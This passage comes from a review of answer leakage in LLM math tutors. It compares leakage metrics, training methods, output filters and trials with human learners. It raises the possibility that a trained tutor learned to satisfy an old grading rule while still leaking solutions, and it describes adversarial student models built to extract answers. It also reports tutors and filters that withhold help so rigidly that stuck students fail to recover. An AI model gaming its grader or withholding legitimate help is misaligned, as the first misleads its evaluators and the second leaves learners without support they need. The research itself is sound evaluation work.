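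A small change in the rule for what counts as leakage can change the leak rate a lot if much of a tutor's help lies near the boundary. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) graded help on a five-level scale that they validated against human annotations. They applied it to 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students in a university AI course. More than 95% of the replies fell into two categories, explaining and solving. A rule that counted only solving as leakage would give a much lower rate than one that also counted explaining, unless nearly all those replies were solutions.

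Macina and colleagues do not say which penalty weight produced the published TutorRL-7B model, so its 82.8% result cannot be matched to any single 2025 result. The model wrote no hidden thinking text in their tests, which suggests that it is not one of the versions trained to plan in such text.

TutorRL's training still reduced leakage in the 2026 test. The untrained model produced about 13 leaking dialogues for every clean one, and TutorRL-7B produced about 4.8, a drop by a factor of 2.7. In the 2025 test, the same ratio fell by a factor of 1.2 at λ = 0.5 and 7.3 at λ = 1.5. Training could therefore have improved the tutor by a similar amount in both tests, with the stricter test raising all the leakage rates.

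The figures also fit a less favorable explanation, that the tutor learned to satisfy the old rule and gives away solutions in forms that only the new rule covers. The improvement was only 10.1 percentage points in the 2026 test, compared with 18.7 in 2025 at λ = 0.75.

Researchers could separate these explanations without training any new models by having both judge models score the dialogues from both studies under both rules. If the tutor was counted as leaking the answer in 90% of the 2025 dialogues under the new rule, the rule would explain most of the gap. If the rate stayed near 30% whatever the rule and judge, the cause would have to be in the dialogues themselves.

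### Who gives the answer first

A narrower definition of leakage makes it easier to judge. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, count a leak only if the tutor reveals the final answer. They separately count how often the student writes the answer, usually because it followed the tutor's hints or solved the problem itself.

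The test uses 240 grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset, 60 from each of four difficulty levels. The tutor has the answer and instructions to withhold it, while the student model has instructions to get it. A program searches each message for the digits of the answer. When it finds them, a judge model decides whether the message reveals the answer.

For tutor messages, the judge and two human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.81. The average comes from only 30 examples, but it is well above the agreement between the raters in Kadir's study, who decided whether a reply revealed too much.

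The table gives the rates for the simplest student model that Zhao and colleagues tried. A conversation ends as soon as either side gives the answer, so a student that solves the problem quickly leaves the tutor less time to leak it. The last column adjusts for this by dividing the tutor's rate by the share of conversations in which the student did not write the answer. This assumes that no conversation is counted as both a leak by the tutor and an answer by the student.

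| Tutor | Tutor reveals the answer | Student writes the answer | Tutor reveals it when the student doesn't write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 75% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 64% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 61% | 36% |
| TutorRL-7B | 17% | 66% | 50% |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 37% | 54% |
| MathDial-SFT | 40% | 18% | 49% |

The first three tutors are ordinary models with a tutoring prompt, and the other three had special training. MathDial-SFT learned to imitate the tutoring dialogues in MathDial, and SocraticLM learned from 35,000 synthetic ones. Both revealed the answer much more often than the ordinary models. In the 2025 test by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, SocraticLM leaked in 40.4% of dialogues and a Qwen2.5-7B tutor trained by imitation in 36.0%, compared with 29.3% for Qwen2.5-7B without that training. Tutors trained by imitation leaked more in both studies, even though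 the studies define leakage differently.

One possible reason is that human tutors often tell students the answer or solve problems with them. These made up about 29% of the tutors' moves in the recorded sessions behind TutorMoments. A model that imitates such sessions would learn to do the same. This doesn't explain SocraticLM, whose dialogues were synthetic.

When Zhao and colleagues used a student model trained to press for answers, both TutorRL-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which it was trained, revealed the answer in over 80% of conversations. TutorRL's rate was three points higher, a difference that could easily be chance on 240 problems, so the advantage its training produced in the other two tests did not appear in this one. TutorRL did take longer to reveal the answer, averaging 8.7 turns instead of 6.4.

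The student's column doesn't measure how well the tutor teaches. With Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor, the student wrote the answer in 47% of conversations on the hardest problems and 78% on the easiest, many of which it could presumably have solved alone. The column also includes conversations in which the student reached the answer through near-complete hints. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much better at withholding direct answers but sometimes gave hints that were too transparent. Under their definition, such a conversation would not count as a leak by the tutor.

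### Helpfulness and teaching scores

Developers often evaluate models with general scores of reply quality. They would not need separate leakage tests if these scores reliably ranked guidance above answers.

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) compares such scores with human preferences between two tutor replies.

The raters were told to prefer a reply that did not reveal the final answer over one that did. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the raters on 64% and 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A model built for tutoring, evidently the one from MathTutorBench, agreed on 69%. These figures show that all three models often disagreed with the raters, but not how often each model preferred an answer to a hint, because they include pairs in which neither reply gave the answer away.

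Kadir's results show more directly that a helpfulness score can miss leakage. Three Gemini models judged tutors' replies to the same 599 prompts, rating helpfulness from 1 to 2. A tutor based on Gemini 3.5 and one based on Gemini 2.5 had almost the same helpfulness scores, 1.918 and 1.897, but a majority of the judges found leakage in 181 of the Gemini 3.5 tutor's replies and 19 of the Gemini 2.5 tutor's.

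Scores for teaching quality can have the same weakness if they cover one reply at a time. Qwen3-14B, the base model, leaked in 98% of dialogues in EDUARDO's environment, but MathTutorBench's rating model still scored its next message higher than the human teacher's in 70.2% of cases on MathDial. The figure was 71.4% for the trained 14B tutor, which leaked in 32% of dialogues, and 74.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaked in 5%.

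A judge that read whole dialogues scored the untrained 14B model 1.24 and the trained one 3.17 on the five-point teaching scale of Macina and colleagues. These scores are not exactly comparable with the rating model's, because the two assessed different conversations. Still, the gap fits the earlier point that a tutor can give a solution away over several messages that each look reasonable.

Students' ratings are no substitute either. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) found that two measures of how students engaged with an AI tutor's feedback were the most reliable predictors of whether they rated it highly helpful. Most measures of teaching quality had a weak or inconsistent relationship with the ratings.

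### Over-help in replayed lessons

A leak rate counts every disclosure as a fault, even when the student needed it. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for rewarding tutors that withhold answers without checking whether that was appropriate at the time. In their benchmark, TutorMoments, a language model takes over as the tutor at moments that teachers marked, and another plays the student.

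One of the scores measures, from 0 to 1, how well the tutor avoids over-help, which means too much support of any kind, including leakage. Macina and colleagues tested each tutor on 100 moments, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that stated the benchmark's criteria.

| Tutor | Plain prompt | Prompt with the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before EDUARDO training | 0.52 | 0.81 |
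| EDUARDO 27B | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

With 100 moments, the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most about 0.07. Training raised the score under the plain prompt by 0.24, which is well beyond chance, but EDUARDO's lead over the three commercial models under that prompt could be due to chance. When the prompt states the criteria, those models score higher than EDUARDO, and training raises the score by only 0.05.

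EDUARDO's scaffolding score also rose under the plain prompt, from 0.60 to 0.96, so the tutor did not avoid over-help by giving hardly any help. Its rigor score, which covers pushing the student to reason, rose only from 0.31 to 0.44.

EDUARDO never trained with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the student model used here, so these results are evidence that the change in behavior is not specific to the Llama student. The judge was again Gemini 3.1 Pro, so anything it tends to miss would affect both these scores and the leak rates from EDUARDO's own environment.

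### Checks that do not rest on one judge

A program can record whether the tutor or the student first wrote the known answer in each dialogue. Researchers could compare the resulting rates across studies, even if the studies use different judges. To limit the false alarms described earlier, they could exclude problems whose answers are small numbers or appear in the problem text. The remaining count would be a rough minimum for leakage because it misses disguised answers and near-complete hints.

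To detect leakage through near-complete hints, researchers need to measure how much of the work the student did. They can divide a solution into steps and record whether the tutor or the student wrote each one first. In the earlier price problem, the solver has to decide to multiply 1.2 by 0.8, calculate 0.96, write that 0.96 times the original price is 48, decide to divide, and calculate 50. In the exchange where the tutor asked for 1.2 × 0.8 and then for 48 ÷ 0.96, the student did only the two calculations out of these five steps.

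Even that share makes the tutor look better than it should, because both of the student's steps were calculations. The student made none of the three decisions, so researchers should count decisions and calculations separately. Recording who wrote each step first also keeps the student's share from rising when the student repeats the tutor's steps. A model would probably produce this share, as with the independent-work score that Macina and colleagues used to monitor training, but a person can check each attribution against the transcript.

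Another check is to give a new student the problem and the tutor's messages, but none of the first student's work. EDUARDO's test does the reverse, hiding the tutor's words and keeping the student's. Researchers can then divide the improvement from the tutor's messages by the improvement from a full solution, the same calculation as for worked examples.

As an invented example, suppose the second student solves the price problem in 4 of 16 attempts alone and in all 16 with the full solution. With the tutor's two narrow questions, it succeeds in 15, which is 0.92 of the improvement the full solution gives. With only the question of whether both changes are 20% of the same amount, it succeeds in 7, or 0.25 of that improvement. The check could therefore distinguish these two sets of messages, even though neither states the answer.

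Tutors often repeat or confirm what the first student has found, and a message like "Yes, 50 is right" would give the second student the answer. For this check, researchers would have to remove such messages or stop the transcript before the first student writes the answer.

A high share can also mean that the hints taught the method well. To tell good teaching from leakage, researchers could give the hints to a much weaker model that can do arithmetic but rarely benefits from a good question. If that model also succeeds, the hints probably left only arithmetic to do.

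### Checking each message before the student sees it

All these checks measure leakage after it has happened. Kadir's system instead tries to stop it by checking each reply before the student sees it. The tutor's parameters stay unchanged, and each reply goes through four stages:

1. A selector chooses how much the tutor may disclose. The five levels are asking for the student's next step, offering a subgoal without the decisive calculation, stating a concept without applying it, naming a procedure for the student to carry out, and giving a worked answer.
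2. A language model writes the reply.
3. A program checks the reply against the chosen level. In the stricter of two modes, another language model also checks it against the conversation so far and the reference solution.
4. If a check rejects the reply or fails to run, the system sends a prepared message for that level instead.

The system also requires permission to give a worked answer to that specific problem, from an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy. In tests, it accepted all 20 authorized requests for answers and rejected all 40 that lacked valid permission. The system can therefore let the tutor reveal an answer when a teacher has decided it should, which a fixed penalty on leakage cannot do.

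The next table gives results for the same 599 prompts. The first three rows use the same replies from Gemini 3.5, and the last row uses only prepared messages that offer a subgoal.

| System | Flagged by most judges | Flagged by any judge | Replies replaced | Helpfulness (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 181 | 392 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Program check | 11 | 254 | 503 | 1.39 |
| Strict check | 0 | 237 | 581 | 1.30 |
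| Prepared subgoal messages, no check | 0 | 54 | Not applicable | 1.37 |

The strict check removed every majority flag by replacing 97% of the replies with prepared messages. A system that always sent the subgoal message did better on both leakage and helpfulness. The Gemini 2.5 tutor described earlier had 19 majority flags without any check and lost almost no helpfulness. Its replies came from a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the check, but it suggests that a better tutor may help more than a stricter filter.

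Kadir then fixed a plan, had it timestamped, and repeated the test with 40 new problems and 480 conversations. The check reduced conversations with a majority flag from 42 to 8, a drop of 7.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 13.1). It replaced 336 of 800 replies, a much smaller share than before, and mean helpfulness fell by 0.19. Six of the eight remaining failures involved the same problem, and one of the eight appeared only after the system had substituted a prepared message.

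Leakage fell by about half according to the human raters, compared with about four fifths according to the model judges. At least two of the three raters identified leakage in 32 of 117 conversations before the check and 16 of 119 after it. All three raters also found the checked replies less helpful.

Rewriting a rejected reply may have fewer drawbacks than replacing it. Zhao and colleagues tested a tutor in which a judge model checks each reply for the answer and, if it finds the answer, another model rewrites the reply. With the same simple student as before, this lowered the share of conversations in which the tutor revealed the answer from 14% to 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 10% to 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4% to 0% for Qwen2.5-32B. The student reached the answer slightly more often with all three tutors.

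However, the same judge appears to trigger the rewriting and count the leaks afterwards, so a leak that it misses would reach the student and go uncounted. The rewriting also targets only stated answers, so a reply that leaves the student a single sum to do can pass unchanged.

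## What telling and withholding do for human learners

Penalizing leakage makes sense only if leaks harm human learners. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues treat this as settled, writing that passively consuming correct answers "does not lead to learning". Neither they nor Macina and colleagues tested their tutors on people, so the evidence has to come from trials of other tutors, mostly general-purpose models with a tutoring prompt.

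### Two versions of GPT-4 in a high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison. It reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or a transcript to reread. Every exam problem was conceptually similar to a practice problem, so the exam tested near transfer.

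The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of support during practice. The control group had only textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a chat interface that prompted GPT-4 to help the student solve the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, whose prompt also contained the correct solution, common mistakes supplied by teachers, and an instruction to give hints but not the answer. In the table, each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect for that group.

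| Support during practice | Practice score (0–1) | Exam score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse on the exam. The practice score resembles TutorRL's same-problem test because students earned it while they could see GPT Base's help. A reward based on practice scores would have ranked GPT Base above the control group's textbook.

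GPT Tutor removed the harm but did not measurably improve learning. Its estimated effect on the exam was −0.004, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.02. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have disengaged once they realized they would not get answers. That is hard to reconcile with their practice score, which was more than twice the control group's. The hints may instead have left students so little to decide that they finished the practice problems without learning to choose the steps, as in funnelling, but the published scores are not enough to show whether this happened.

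The two AI tutors also differed in accuracy. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time, so wrong answers, rather than being given answers at all, may have harmed its students. To check this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it rarely got wrong. Its reasoning errors sharply lowered practice scores but had little effect on the matching exam problems, so the researchers concluded that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch".

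A GPT Base that never made mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by an estimated 0.035, about two thirds of the total loss. The standard error of that estimate is 0.027, however, so the trial is good evidence that unrestricted GPT-4 lowers exam scores but only suggestive evidence that giving students correct answers does.

The students did not notice these effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

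### Answers before and after an attempt

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. GPT-5 had the solutions in its prompt, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

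In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these problems and the control group 74%. The method of excluding weak participants may have exaggerated that gap, because people who could not do fractions could still pass the screening with the AI's help. In the second experiment, a test beforehand screened them out, and the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more problems in all three experiments, although the difference in the second could be due to chance.

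Both groups in the fraction experiments saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. The control group normally saw it after trying the problem, whereas the AI group could get it before trying. The control group did better even though its members saw solutions too, so the result fits poorly with a rule that treats every disclosed solution alike.

None of the experiments assigned anyone to an AI that only gave hints. In the second, the researchers asked participants how they had used the assistant:

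| Group | Participants | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The first two rows are not clear evidence against hinting, because people chose how to use the AI. In the third row, people who ignored the assistant worked under nearly the same conditions as the control group, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. Self-selection could therefore explain the whole 11-point gap between hints and answers, even though the groups had similar scores beforehand. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a Socratic AI would avoid the loss. They also tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so the experiments don't measure lasting effects.

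Oreopoulos and colleagues used a delayed test. They randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee to a mathematics platform with an AI tutor designed to avoid direct answers, or to the same platform without it. Both versions had videos, feedback and worked solutions. Some students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, which made copying an answer less useful because they still had to solve the next question.

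The AI tutor slowed students down, so they finished about one question fewer in the first exercise, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a test about a week later, among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on material from the first exercise, but no higher on the corresponding material they had not practiced. The gain is only marginally significant, but it is not trivial for a single session, since it is about as large as the effect of practicing the topic at all.

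Together, these trials provide fairly good evidence against handing out solutions on demand, but much weaker evidence that students learn more from a tutor that withholds them than from ordinary practice.

### Learners who stay stuck

Withholding has its own failures. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1,260 real sessions from a university chemistry course. The GPT-4o-based tutor was instructed never to solve the problem and to ask one question at a time. The researchers identified 6,630 student turns with an impasse, meaning an error, expressed uncertainty or a request for help. They counted a student as recovered if their next reply was completely correct.

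Each further turn in an impasse lowered the odds of recovery by 12.7%, so the odds halved after about five turns. The longer a student was stuck, the less useful questions became and the more useful it was to respond directly to the error. After a scripted question failed, students recovered in 28.1% of cases if the tutor repeated the question and in 39.8% if the tutor addressed the error. Students who left early had typically made no progress while the tutor kept asking for the relevant concepts, and they never reached the calculation.

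These are associations, because nobody randomized the tutor's moves, and a tutor can address an error only if the student has offered something to correct. A correct next reply also doesn't establish that the student learned, because a near-complete hint would produce one too.

The same researchers replayed 150 of the impasses with different prompts. A tutor without restrictions gave the answer directly in 50.7% of its replies. A tutor told only not to give answers asked a follow-up question every time. A ban evidently doesn't specify what a model should do when a question has failed, and a leakage penalty may have the same gap.

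Some students keep practicing a skill for a long time without mastering it, which researchers who study older tutoring programs call wheel-spinning. These students do not always ask for help, and *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (2020), a study of hints in tutoring software, cites work suggesting that unproductive persistence may go together with avoiding help. A tutor that helps only on request would miss the students who don't ask. Giving help can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to receive help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. The ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help.

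### Productive failure

The best-known argument for letting students struggle is based on productive failure, a teaching design developed by Manu Kapur, one of EDUARDO's three authors. Students first work on a problem they cannot yet solve, then receive instruction. According to Ahtisham and colleagues' summary of the research, this order can deepen conceptual understanding, but the benefit depends on how teachers support the struggle.

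The design delays the explanation but still provides it. If a tutor withholds the solution until the conversation runs out of turns, the student experiences the failure but never gets the explanation. According to a 2003 study of human tutoring by Kurt VanLehn and colleagues, which Ahtisham and colleagues cite, tutors' explanations also work best after the student reaches an impasse. Confusion can help students who resolve it, but it does harm when it turns into frustration or boredom.

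Under EDUARDO's rules, the tutor may name the method after the student has attempted the problem. But it may not state the final answer before the student does, no matter how many attempts have failed.

### How much human tutors tell

In the TutorMoments sessions, roughly 29% of human tutors' moves were telling students answers or solving problems with them (Zhang and colleagues, cited by Macina and colleagues). The tutors were trained volunteers and college students in a work-study program, and they taught children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked 738 moments in these sessions that called for making the work more accessible and 260 that called for making it more demanding. These students often needed support, which can take many forms other than answers.

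Macina and colleagues do not consider these tutors a standard to imitate, and the 29% comes with no measure of what the children learned. SCALE, an education research initiative at Stanford, cites meta-analyses that put the average benefit of human tutoring at 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations. But those meta-analyses cover other tutors, whose rate of telling may differ.

Some of the telling is probably avoidable. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a randomized trial of Tutor CoPilot, which gives human tutors suggested replies while they teach. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were more likely to master the topic. The suggestions may have improved the tutoring in other ways, so the trial does not isolate the effect of telling less.

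### What a simulated student cannot show

If answers on demand harm people, they probably do so by replacing practice at finding solutions. The simulated student can't improve through practice because its parameters stay fixed. This may be why its gain in EDUARDO's ablation was about 0.24 whether it copied the solution or constructed it, while the human students who used GPT Base and those who used GPT Tutor ended up with clearly different exam scores.

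The simulation also misses the downsides of withholding. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated student lacks the working memory, emotions and developmental misconceptions of human learners. It answers the fifth narrow question as readily as the first, and makes all sixteen test attempts whatever happened in the dialogue. It cannot quit, as the chemistry students could, or skip a problem, as Liu and colleagues' participants did. A more detailed persona does not solve this. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated students a description of a real child's behavior and the full original transcript, but the simulated students still learned unrealistically well.

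A low gain with a simulated student is not enough to conclude that a tutor withholds too much for people. LearnLM's low gain with the simulated student of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made it seem to withhold too much to be useful. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM's messages. Both tutored groups did better on a fresh problem than students who had received only a fixed hint, whose success rate was 56.2%. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the trial involved human supervision and a different comparison group.

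### What the penalty would have to depend on

TutorRL subtracts the same penalty λ whether the tutor reveals the method in its first message or after four failed attempts. Evidence from human learners suggests that the penalty should differ between these cases. Psychologists who study contingent tutoring recommend making help more specific after a failure and less specific after a success, and *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes an AI tutor that adjusts its help in this way.

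A reward could use the same principle. Suppose a judge grades each tutor message on the five levels that Kadir's system uses, from asking for the student's next step (1) to giving a worked answer (5). The penalty for a message could then be

penalty = λ · max(0, level given − level warranted)

The warranted level might start at 1, rise by one with each genuine failed attempt, and fall when the student takes a correct step. In the earlier problem about a price that rises and falls by 20%, telling the student to multiply 1.2 by 0.8 names a procedure, which is level 4. The tutor would receive a penalty of 3λ for saying this in its first message, but no penalty after three failed attempts.

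How much help a tutor gives at first should depend on the student's prior knowledge. A student who has never seen the method may need a demonstration early, as research on worked examples suggests, while one who usually solves such problems should get very little help. In training, the simulated student's solve rate without help already provides this information, but with people the tutor would have to infer it from their work.

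This formula still penalizes only excessive help. To match the chemistry sessions, the reward would also need to penalize repeating a question that has just failed, and to define an attempt strictly enough to close the loopholes described earlier for guesses and deliberately poor hints.

Simulation cannot determine how quickly the warranted level of help should rise, because simulated students don't benefit from struggling or get tired of it. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning real students to tutors that explain the solution after one failed attempt, after three, or never, and testing the students a week later. None of the trials described here varied when the tutor explained the solution.
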